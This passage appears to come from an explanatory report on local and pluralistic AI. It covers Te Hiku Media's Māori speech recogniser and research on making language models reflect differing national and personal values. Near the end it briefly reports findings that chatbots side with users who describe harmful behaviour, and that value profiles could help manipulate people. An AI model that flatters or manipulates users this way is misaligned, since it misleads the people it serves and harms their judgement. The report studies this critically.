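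The complaint about free labour applies to Te Hiku. Volunteers recorded 310 hours of speech for it in a competition, and the group that contributed most won $5,000. If each recorded hour took three hours of work, paying everyone $25 an hour would have cost about $23,000, which is not much for a technology project. But one contributor, the educator Te Mihinga Komene, stressed that people still owned their audio and that Te Hiku would act as its guardian. Volunteers who keep their rights and want the language to survive have a reason to work for nothing. A company that plans to sell the result can't rely on that reason, so it should pay the people who record for it.

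One way to check whether participation is only symbolic is to ask which decisions it changed. At Te Hiku, for example, language specialists stopped the release of a new model that scored better on the usual measure. If participants have no such power, the developer should at least tell them at the start that their role is advisory.

Capture by elites is harder to rule out. Elders and native speakers set Te Hiku's direction in 2013, whereas most Māori are not fluent. Elders are well placed to lead a project about their own speech, but they would be much less suitable as the only advisers on how a chatbot should answer a teenager's questions about contraception, for the reasons Okin gave about men who speak for a culture. Developers can pay participants so that people who can't afford to miss work can attend. They can also choose some participants by lottery, meet less powerful members separately,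 publish what each group asked for, and explain any refusals. These measures make capture more difficult, but they add to the cost, and people may still disagree after a fair hearing.

### From a value to a test

Abstract values give engineers little guidance. In an example from Tzeng and Dignum, two people both appeal to the good of the community, but one defends a polluting factory because it provides jobs and the other opposes it because it pollutes. A design team therefore has to describe what the system must do in a particular situation and what would count as failure. Te Hiku's published accounts contain several requirements of this kind.

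| Value | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for the region's speech | Spell words correctly when people pronounce them the northern way | Language specialists read the transcripts |
| Usefulness for interviews | Keep transcribing when a second person starts to speak | An hour of radio news with frequent changes of speaker |
| Community control of data | Nobody may use the tools for surveillance | Each user signs a binding agreement |

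The last test is much weaker than the others, because a user can sign a promise and then break it. To check for this, Te Hiku would need the right to inspect what its users do and enough staff to carry out the inspections.

### Getting data with consent

Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with the correct text. Te Hiku wanted the software because so few people could transcribe, which also made it hard to get the transcripts needed to build it. It therefore wrote the sentences first and asked people to read them aloud, which beginners could do. Dance troupes and canoe-racing teams competed to record the most. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had made some 200,000 recordings, a total of around seven minutes per person on average. Mahelona and Jones (2020), in *Indigenous ASR*, credit this data with making the first Māori speech recogniser possible.

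Those volunteers knew that they were helping to train a computer. The elders the station interviewed in the 1990s could not have foreseen this, and many have since died. The local tribes gave permission to digitise the archive, so consent for the old recordings was collective. This is reasonable when nobody can ask the speaker, but it doesn't settle what should happen if the tribe approves and the speaker's granddaughter objects.

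Te Hiku also accepts conditions from others. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, listed four conditions for the use of its recordings. Nobody may profit from the access, the material must have been broadcast before, and Te Hiku may reuse it only as agreed. The tools must also be reviewed to see whether they have become better at handling dialects and transcribing names that are no longer in use. This review is a good model for other data agreements because it checks whether the promised benefit was delivered.

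Large companies usually collect speech differently. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) criticised OpenAI's speech recognition model, which was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. By 2024, Te Hiku was using about 5,000 hours. Asking for permission limits how much data a developer can get, so a local project has to compensate with better data or closer attention to errors.

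### An average that hid a dialect

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Te Hiku reduced this rate from 27% to 10% by moving to a newer kind of neural network and adding to its roughly 400 hours of training data. The figures don't show how much each change helped.

One later version was meant to fix a problem with interviews, in which the software stopped transcribing when a second person began to speak. The engineers joined clips of different speakers to give it more training examples. The problem mostly went away and the error rate fell. But when the language specialists read the transcripts, they found that the software had become worse at transcribing northern speakers.

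In the far north, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h". They say *whakarongo* ("to listen") as "hakarongo" but spell it in the standard way, and earlier versions had handled this. The new version sometimes turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, a meaningless combination of the words for "dance" and "front". The average could improve despite such errors, as an invented example shows.

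| Speakers | Words in the test | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far north | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 250 (25%) |
| Elsewhere | 9,000 | 1,080 (12%) | 810 (9%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,200 (12%) | 1,060 (10.6%) |

A team that looked only at the bottom row would release a version that made twice as many mistakes with the speech of the people it was for.

Te Hiku held the release back. It was willing to tolerate another new fault, in which the software confused the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because the sentences were still grammatical. The two faults affect the word error rate in much the same way, so the team needed people who knew the language to tell them apart. The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English recordings had trained the software to write an "h" whenever the audio contained one. They added about 90 hours of regionally varied recordings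 and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between languages. This fixed the dialect problem well enough for release, and the overall error rate fell further. Other teams may have to accept a slightly worse average to serve a small group properly.

*Data Science platform*, a web page from MBIE, the government ministry that funds the project, reports that Te Hiku's 2023 model was at least 50% more accurate in both Māori and New Zealand English than models from companies such as Meta and OpenAI. This is fairly good evidence that a small local team can beat a general system, but it doesn't show whether the advantage came from better data, from the specialists or from a test designed around Te Hiku's own aims. General models have improved a great deal since 2023, so a community starting now should test the current ones before building its own.

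Speech that mixes languages is even harder. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that Te Hiku's software is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English. Its error rate is therefore more than twice as high when people switch between the two languages, which many bilingual people do in ordinary conversation.

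### After the release

The Penda clinics found that a good tool may achieve little until staff get help using it. Te Hiku has put its models into a transcription website, an app called Rongo that gives learners feedback on their pronunciation, and a service that other developers can build on. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes a sound archive that is exploring the transcription tool with Te Hiku. Each new collection needs its own test, because software that works on studio interviews may do poorly on an old field recording.

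Reaching ordinary users is a separate problem. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on the Irish language, told the Pulitzer Center that a website is no substitute for having a language tool on everybody's phone. Getting a tool onto everybody's phone usually requires a large company. Tukaki (2026) reports in *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* that Google worked with New Zealand's Māori Language Commission to improve how its maps pronounce place names. Drivers will hear the improved pronunciation without installing anything, but Google still controls the product.

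After release, the operator should check a larger share of the speech from small tribes than from large ones. There are no correct transcripts to compare the system's output with, so somebody has to check a sample by hand. If the true error rate is 10%, a sample of 1,000 words will usually give a result between 8% and 12%. A sample of 100 words could easily give anything from 4% to 16%, which is too wide a range to reveal a problem. The real uncertainty is greater, since one unclear speaker can produce many errors. An operator who samples each tribe in proportion to its size will therefore learn least about the smallest ones.

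People also need a way to stop misuse. Te Hiku's licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which means the station looks after the data without owning it. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) explains that developers must sign a legally binding agreement to use the station's language service. They may not use it for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building their own collections of the language. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who submit recordings for processing remain the guardians of that data.

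Te Hiku's data licence can't bind a company that takes Māori speech from the web without signing the licence. Kukutai notes that New Zealand's Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy rights, and suggests that Māori communities may be the best defence. In 2022, no other organisation had used the licence, and people doubted whether it was enforceable, which can't be tested until someone breaches it. A government lab has nevertheless made it the default for cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

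It also protects the community from outsiders more than it protects members from the community's own institutions. A woman who wants a recording of her grandmother's voice removed needs someone other than the engineers to hear her case. Even if she wins, deleting the recording will not remove what the model has learned from it. The team would have to retrain the model without it, so a promise that people can withdraw their data should include a date for the next retraining.

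### The four principles as requirements

Each of Leibo and colleagues' four design principles can become a requirement that a buyer could check, although they did not build a system to test the principles.

Contextual grounding means that a system has information about the setting in which people use it. A tester could check this by changing one fact about the setting and seeing whether only the relevant parts of the answer change. For example, telling a transcriber that a speaker comes from the far north should affect how it interprets an "h" but not how it writes numbers. Leibo and colleagues adopt the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately for its context. A nurse may need to know that a patient is pregnant when the patient's employer has no legitimate reason to know. A requirement for contextual grounding should therefore cover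 where the information may go as well as what the system receives.

Community customisation means communities can shape the norms of the AI they use, within limits set by the wider society. A buyer could ask for settings that local people can change without hiring an engineer, and a record of who changed what. Leibo and colleagues suggest that many local versions could branch from one general model, whose provider would maintain the basic safety limits. This would be much cheaper than building a model from scratch, but the community would depend on a provider that might alter or withdraw the model.

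Under continual adaptation, a system keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval after its release. An update can damage something that used to work, as Te Hiku's lost dialect shows, so every update should have to pass all the old tests before anyone uses it. People can also manipulate the feedback, for example by organising to mark down every answer that treats a minority fairly. Leibo and colleagues recognise this problem and call for decentralised feedback that grows stronger under attack, but don't explain how to build it.

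Polycentric governance spreads decisions among users, app developers, platforms and regulators, each with a defined role. A buyer can ask for a document that lists who decides what and who can switch the system off. Te Hiku comes close to this arrangement, because contributors, the tribes, RNZ and the government each control something it needs. The risk is that everyone assumes somebody else is checking. Polycentric governance also has to limit how communities customise a system. If a community's leaders set a chatbot to hide information about divorce from wives, the wives need an authority outside the community that can overrule the leaders.

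### UNESCO's country assessments

UNESCO tries to apply its common principles country by country through its Readiness Assessment Methodology, published in 2023. A national team, usually working with the government and local experts, answers questions about the country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. The team then writes a report with recommendations. UNESCO does not rank the countries. Two governments that accept the same principle of privacy could therefore get different advice. One might be told to pass a data protection law, and the other to hire inspectors to enforce the law it already has.

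By 2025, more than 70 countries had started or finished an assessment, according to UNESCO. Chile was among the first to finish. In 2024 it updated its national AI policy, and its government sent an AI bill to Congress. The assessment may have helped, but Chile had adopted its first AI policy in 2021 and might have revised it anyway. New policies and bills are also only indirect evidence of benefit, since they don't show whether any AI system now treats people better.

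A country assessment can identify missing laws, skills and internet connections, which a small design team can't supply by itself, but it is too broad to replace the design work. For example, an assessment of New Zealand might recommend more support for the Māori language, but it would be unlikely to reveal that a speech model had stopped recognizing northern pronunciation. UNESCO has a separate Ethical Impact Assessment for individual projects, which is closer to what a hospital or school needs before buying a system.

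### What it costs and who can pay

In 2019, the government awarded Te Hiku and its partner, Dragonfly Data Science, NZ$13 million over seven years for their language platform, or about NZ$1.9 million a year, according to RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori* (2019). The station also bought its AI computer at half price. Each round of testing needed three or four engineers and two or three language specialists, and the specialists are harder to replace because few people have their knowledge. The first funding to teach computers Māori came five years after the elders' meeting, and the larger government grant came more than a year after that.

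Much of this cost stays the same however many people use the result. At $1.9 million a year, a tool costs $19 per user if it has 100,000 users and $1,900 per user if it has 1,000. Te Hiku had other advantages. Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population, and their tribes have considerable political and economic power. Their language also resembles English in its alphabet and sounds, so the team could adapt software made for English. Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest, has about a dozen speakers left, and one of its words can express a whole English sentence, so existing methods may not work at all.

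Communities can reduce the work by sharing data. A researcher in the Cook Islands, where people speak a language related to Māori, started from Te Hiku's Māori data and reached about 70% transcription accuracy with only tens of hours of local recordings. The transcripts are probably too inaccurate to publish, but a fluent speaker could use them as drafts to correct.

A local AI system needs a way to keep running after its gifts and grants run out. *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) describes a voice model whose creator wants three Waikato tribes, rather than his university, to be its guardians. A local company donated a year of hosting and computing power, after which someone else will have to pay. The government's commitment to the programme that funds Te Hiku's platform runs only to 2027. Tribal radio has also had money troubles. Its national network considered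 going to court over a possible loss of public funding, according to The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Māngai Pāho's vision for Māori news*.

Most local projects can be much cheaper than Te Hiku's because they don't need a new model. Penda adapted its tool by rewriting instructions and changing when advice appeared. A clinic or school should try that first, then consider adding local data to an existing model, and collect thousands of hours of its own data only if both fail. Even the cheapest project needs to pay local people to test the system. Companies that sell general systems can afford this more easily than the communities that use them, but a community that accepts their money should insist on a contract that lets its own reviewers delay a release.

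## How can one model serve people who disagree?

Te Hiku's language specialists could tell the engineers when a transcript was wrong, because Māori has standard spellings. Users of a general chatbot, by contrast, often disagree about the right answer, and most of them will never have a version built for their own community. Some developers are therefore trying to make one model serve people with conflicting values. They call this pluralistic alignment, which aims to account for people's disagreements instead of averaging them away.

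### What pooling does to a minority

Take the young woman whose parents want her to turn down a job in a distant city. Answer *x* begins with her own plans, and answer *y* begins with her duties to her parents. In an invented population, 60% of people belong to group A, whose members prefer *x* with probability 0.9. The other 40% belong to group B, whose members prefer *x* with probability 0.2. If developers pool everyone's choices, the share who prefer *x* is:

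0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

A standard reward model learns scores whose difference reproduces this share on a logarithmic scale:

score gap = ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49

A chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer will give *x* to everyone, which satisfies 90% of group A and 20% of group B.

If the chatbot knew which group each user belonged to, it could give *x* to group A and *y* to group B. It would then satisfy 86% of users (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8). The remaining 14% disagree with most of their own group, as many people do within any country.

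In practice, a chatbot has to guess the user's group from clues such as language. A member of group A whom it mistakes for a member of B gets *y*, so her chance of being satisfied falls from 0.9 to 0.1. For a member of group B, the same mistake cuts the chance from 0.8 to 0.2. If the chatbot misidentifies a share *e* of each group, the share of satisfied users is:

0.86 − (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6)*e* = 0.86 − 0.72*e*

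When *e* reaches 1/3, the result is 0.62 and the gain over giving everyone *x* has gone.

| What the chatbot does | Group A satisfied | Group B satisfied | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone *x* | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Gives each group its favourite, with no mistakes | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| Gives each group its favourite, but misidentifies a third of users | 63% | 60% | 62% |

The first and last rows have the same average, but group B does three times as well in the last. A developer who cares most about the worst-off group would accept the mistakes, and group A would have reason to complain.

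### Three aims

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three ways a model could handle disagreement, following Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024). They illustrate all three with a hypothetical city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets, where 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change.

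| Aim | What the model does | What a tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents all three positions | Whether it covers the positions that people hold |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a stated viewpoint, such as one that puts access for people with limited mobility first | Whether the answer is faithful to that viewpoint |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | Whether its shares match people's |

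Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. Wu and Bodhwani measure it by coverage, the share of people's positions that the model mentions, and validity, the share of the model's positions that people really hold. If a model mentioned the first two positions and added a bicycle ban that nobody supports, it would score two-thirds on each. Testers need both measures because a model could get full coverage by listing every position it could generate.

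For steerable pluralism, a tester has to check that the model moved in the right direction, as well as that it moved:

gain = distance from the group's views before steering − distance after steering

If a model began to oppose every car-free street after learning that a user was 80, it would be responding to her age. But if most 80-year-olds wanted to expand car-free streets with exemptions, the gain from this change could be negative.

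Distributional pluralism requires the model's answers to be about as common as people's:

P_M(*a* | *q*, *g*) ≈ P_H(*a* | *q*, *g*)

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *q* when the reference group is *g*. The right side is the share of people in that group who give the same answer. Researchers often measure the mismatch with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sides across all answers. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

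The choice of reference group matters a great deal. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equal-sized groups answer a two-option question, and the model gets both groups' answers exactly backwards.

| | People who choose the first option | Model's prediction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The model matches the whole population perfectly but attributes each group's views to the other. A model's answers can also be a small distance from the population's and still omit an opinion. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers and the model splits 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose.

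Distributional pluralism is useful for forecasting a poll, but it would produce strange personal advice. If the chatbot gave *x* to a random 62% of the people who asked about a distant job, it would satisfy 60% of group A and 43% of group B, or 53% overall, fewer than if it gave everyone *x*. Overton pluralism suits a public controversy better than a private decision, since a woman who must answer an employer by Friday may want more than a list of viewpoints. For personal advice, steerable pluralism is the most promising of the three, provided that she steers the model herself or it has good evidence about her.

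Researchers have tested Overton pluralism less often than the other two aims. Among 29 papers that compared models with evidence from real people, Wu and Bodhwani counted 18 tests of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and four of Overton pluralism. All four Overton tests used a general population, and none checked whether an answer covered the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

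### Telling a model where someone is from

The easiest way to steer a model is to put information about the user in its instructions. This requires no retraining, and the developer can change the information for each user. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of including a country in the prompt. The first stated the user's country ("I am from Kenya"), the second asked the model to answer as if it were from Kenya, and the third asked it to predict how someone from Kenya would answer.

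The researchers asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions, covering 13 countries and seven languages. They calculated the gain in the same way as for steerable pluralism, comparing each model answer with the survey answers of people in that country. All distances run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Gain when the user states a country | Gain from role play | Gain from forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
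| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked best for every model except Claude, for which the choice of method made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 started 0.343 away from people's answers, and forecasting reduced that distance by about a fifth. No model could have reduced its distance to zero, because each gave only one answer to each question. If 62% of Kenyans answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the best single answer is yes, which is still 0.38 away from the Kenyan result. Gemini's score excludes the roughly one-fifth of questions to which it gave no usable answer.

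GPT-5.4 evidently has more information about opinion in these countries than it uses when a user mentions where she is from. This may be a good thing, because a Jordanian who asks a chatbot for its view has not asked for the average Jordanian's. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how far a model should adapt in this case.

The gains were largest on well-known differences between countries, above all religion. The models did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4, for instance, overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Its forecasts for Britain, Canada and the United States improved by no more than 0.025. A model that has learned mainly the well-known differences between countries will be most confident on topics that are common subjects of stereotypes.

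### Fluent models with foreign values

Several countries are building their own language models, partly because they hope a model trained on local languages will reflect local values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in India by comparing six models made for Indian users with six general ones.

On 94 poll questions that divide Indians from Americans, three of the six Indian models gave answers significantly closer to American opinion, and the other three leaned neither way. One question asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, and 53% of Indians said it would, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M, one of the strongest Indian models, gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, although only 63% of Americans chose that answer. By this measure the model fails to represent Indian opinion, but many Indian developers would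 presumably not want it to support military rule.

The researchers also placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. With ordinary instructions, every Indian model was farther from the average Indian than the average American was. The comparisons on customs and etiquette are better evidence, because rewording the instructions can move a model a long way on the map. The questions in those comparisons have agreed answers, and Agarwal and colleagues could also test the general models that some of the Indian models were built from.

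Training models for India mostly failed to add knowledge of India. On questions about Indian customs, three of four Indian models did worse than the general models they were built from, and one did slightly better. On Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M scored 35%, compared with 61% for its Mistral base model, though there were only 29 Indian scenarios, so the difference is about eight questions. In one scenario, a guest passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. The Mistral model recognised the mistake, but Sarvam-M did not.

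The same lack of local knowledge appeared when 115 Indians wrote short texts, most of them with AI suggestions. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, such as pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. The model also suggested a barbecue to someone writing about India's Independence Day. After the researchers told it that its users were Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, but it described them in phrases that an Indian is unlikely to write, such as "spices that tell a story".

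Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. Developers usually start from a general model trained mostly on Western text, then add a much smaller amount of local material. Much of that material is machine-translated from English, so a Hindi text about planning a wedding may still give American advice. The researchers didn't test this explanation by training a model on more Indian writing, but it fits the results.

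Chinese developers have far more resources, but *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports that, of eight models, DeepSeek's were the furthest from China's measured values. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested small models made for Arabic, Russian and Hindi speakers, and none forecast opinion in its own region as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini did. The Arabic model's forecasts were further from Arab opinion than its ordinary answers were. These models are far smaller than the general ones, so size may explain much of the difference.

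### Training on a country's own judgements

Developers can train a model on what people in a country think is right, rather than hoping it will pick up their values from their language. They can do this by fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a specialised set of examples. *LKValues* (2026) surveyed Sri Lankans, kept 40 values that a majority endorsed and built training examples around them. This method leaves out values that matter only to a minority, and the examples are in Sinhala and English but not Tamil, one of the country's two official languages.

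Three of the researchers who had tested the Indian models went on to build a much larger resource. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, turned survey answers into training data in four steps:

1. They took a survey with representative samples from 92 countries and selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education.
2. They kept 41 of 59 groups of questions, those about what people ought to do. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about habits, such as how often someone attends religious services.
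3. For each person and group of questions, an AI model read the person's answers and wrote realistic dilemmas. Each came with one response that fitted the person's answers and another that conflicted with them.
4. For each of five countries, they fine-tuned a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 by direct preference optimisation. This method makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, without a separate reward model.

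The result is about 500,000 comparisons. The people surveyed never saw them, so each one is an AI model's prediction of what someone would prefer. The predictions kept much of the information in the survey answers. A computer could identify which of five countries a person came from 78% of the time using the comparisons, and 89% of the time using the survey answers.

The researchers tested the fine-tuned models against an older study of about 17,300 middle managers, which scored countries on nine traits such as acceptance of hierarchy and planning for the future. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and another AI model scored its answers from 1 to 7. The error was the average distance between these scores and the country's own. Fine-tuning reduced the error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3%, which could have been chance.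 In a separate test for India, training data written around real survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, while the same amount of data written around invented characters reduced it by 7.0%.

Despite these reductions, the five fine-tuned models mostly didn't learn what makes each country distinctive. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries. An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that on acceptance of hierarchy the original model scores 3, the first country scores 6, and the second 5.

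| | Country's score | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 6 | 3 | 3.8 | 27% |
| Second country | 5 | 3 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Difference between the countries | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | |

Both models improved mainly by moving in the same direction, and they differ only a fifth as much as the countries do. Scoring the Indian model against Japan's profile would show how much of its improvement was specific to India. A simpler training method, which only imitates the preferred responses, kept 30% of the variation, so part of the loss comes from the training method rather than the data.

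Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan, who compared pairs of responses without knowing which model had written them. They chose the fine-tuned model over the original 66% of the time. The figure was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where chance could explain the result. Evaluators chose the fine-tuned model 57% of the time over a model trained on Community Alignment, the dataset of real people's choices between AI answers, but chance could explain that result too. The researchers had picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the advantage would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

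The evaluators judged which response was more typical of their country's values, but they weren't asked which one they would rather have received. The answers can differ. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore what they valued and what they thought their community expected, and found that the two differed. When AI models played members of these communities, their answers were usually closer to the expectations people perceived than to people's own values. A model that seems "quintessentially Indian", as one evaluator put it, may therefore be giving Indians what they think other Indians want rather than what they want themselves.

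Training on a country's judgements also means training on all of them, so if a survey respondent thought that men had more right to a job than women, the method produced responses that agreed. The fine-tuned models still changed very little on gender equality, perhaps because of their earlier safety training.

### Reward models for groups and individuals

A developer can also keep the usual reward model but stop pooling the choices. The developer records who made each comparison, then either trains a separate reward model for each group or gives a single model the group as an extra input. The chatbot then learns to write answers that score well for the user's own group. In the example of the distant job, pooling put *x* ahead by 0.49 points, which matched neither group's preferences. Group A's reward model would put *x* ahead by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20 points, and group B's would put *y* ahead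 by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

One person rarely makes enough comparisons to train their own reward model. Some researchers therefore use everyone's comparisons to learn a few shared reward models, then estimate what mixture of them fits each person. One shared model might favour independence and another family duty. A new user who chose the dutiful answer in four of her first five comparisons would get a mixture weighted towards duty. But the shared models are learned from patterns in people's choices, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that a pattern can predict choices well without matching any real value or community. For example, the model that seems to favour independence might actually favour short answers.

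This is a serious risk, because people mostly don't choose between answers based on values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons PRISM participants gave for their choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. The share mentioning values did not rise steadily as the values expressed in the two answers grew further apart.

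People can also choose the same answer for different reasons. Two of Yao and colleagues' participants wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore cared about accuracy, while the one from China cared more about public safety and social order. They would probably disagree about a true report that might cause a panic, but a reward model trained on their first answers would treat them as alike. Yao and colleagues recommend asking people to name and rank the values behind their answers. This gives developers much clearer information, but takes longer than clicking on the better of two replies.

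Even with perfect reward models, someone must choose how to combine them when everyone has to get the same treatment. If the chatbot could not tell groups A and B apart, it could satisfy 62% of people by always giving *x*. If it gave *x* half the time, it would satisfy half of each group, and no other policy would do better for the worse-off group. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that engineering alone can't settle such choices. An AI system may follow its objective perfectly and hide nothing from its overseers, yet still serve one group at another's expense. He thinks people should ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

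### Profiles of a person's values

A developer could avoid grouping users by finding out what each one values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) tested a method based on a 57-item questionnaire. The questionnaire measures how much a person cares about each of 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and personal security, compared with that person's own average.

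Few of these values matter to any one question, so the method selects from them. An AI model rates the relevance of each value to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the program multiplies this rating by the user's priority. For the woman with the distant job offer, the invented figures might be:

| Value | Her priority | Relevance to the question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting nature | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
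| Achievement | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Personal security | +0.9 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| Caring for people close to her | +0.6 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Tradition | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The method picks the two values with the highest products, in her case achievement and caring for people close to her. It instructs the chatbot to base its advice on these values and to give tradition less weight. It leaves out nature, although she cares about that most.

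Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried this on 152 real profiles from the United States and a set of AI-written dilemmas, mainly with a small version of Llama 3.1. They also tried two ways of strengthening the instructions. One, activation steering, adds numbers to the model's internal state as it writes to push the text towards a value, and the other trains a small add-on to the model for each value. An AI rater then judged how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. The match in the table is a rank correlation, which would be 1 if every answer emphasised the values in the user's order.

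| What the model received | Match with the user's values | Logical quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The user's whole profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Instructions about the selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The same instructions, with activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| The same instructions, with trained add-ons | 0.52 | 3.41 |

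Demographic details were practically useless, which is further evidence against guessing people's values from their group. Supplying only the relevant values worked better than supplying the whole profile. The strongest methods made responses somewhat less logical, though the decline was smaller in human readers' ratings than in the AI judge's. Personalised responses matched people's values least well for those who cared most about power, status and achievement, probably because developers train models to be cautious and considerate.

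Human readers barely noticed the difference the instructions made. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the presence of the selected values at 4.44 in ordinary answers and 4.62 in personalised ones. They didn't evaluate the two stronger methods this way, so nobody knows how noticeable their effects would be.

A questionnaire may not even predict what people will care about in a particular situation. Yao and colleagues gave their participants a shorter questionnaire, then asked them to rank the values that mattered in specific dilemmas. When two values had different ranks in a dilemma, the questionnaire correctly predicted which would come first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true connection may be somewhat stronger, since an AI model translated the participants' own words into the questionnaire's ten values and probably made mistakes. But priorities also changed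 with the subject. On average, people put conformity above self-direction in questions about law and justice, but well below it in choices about their own lives. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method adjusts for which values are relevant, but it assumes that the user's order of priorities stays the same.

An accurate profile of a user also helps people who want to manipulate that user. Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that advice framed around someone's values is probably more persuasive to them, whether it comes from a careful adviser or a fraudster. They want users to be asked for consent, to be able to withdraw it, and to know when a system has tailored what they are reading.

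### Satisfaction and welfare

None of these experiments measured whether people's lives improved. Wedgwood and colleagues compared models with surveys, Agarwal and colleagues asked which answers were typical of a country, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked whether answers expressed the right values. In the example of groups A and B, "satisfied" meant only that someone got the answer they would have picked.

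People often pick answers that do them no good. Stanford researchers found that chatbots tend to side with users who ask for advice about conflicts with other people, even when the users describe harmful or illegal behaviour (Stanford University, 2026). The agreeable replies left people less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, yet people preferred them. A reward model trained on such a person's choices would match her preferences very well, but it would learn to favour answers that take her side in every quarrel with her parents.

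Preferences also change with experience. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had about 2,000 British adults talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Some got a version that tried to befriend them, and others got a more distant one. At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to four points. Developers who train on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people like this behaviour in the long run.

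The four weeks of conversation brought no detectable benefit to people's psychological and social health. Kirk and colleagues also let some of the models remember earlier conversations, which made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found them. Remembering conversations is a much cruder kind of personalisation than using a value profile, so a better kind might still help.

Advice can change what people do without making them happier. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported that they had followed its advice. Their long-term well-being did not differ significantly from that of people who had only chatted with it casually. If people follow a chatbot's advice this often, a wrong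 guess about their values could do more damage than a low rating suggests.

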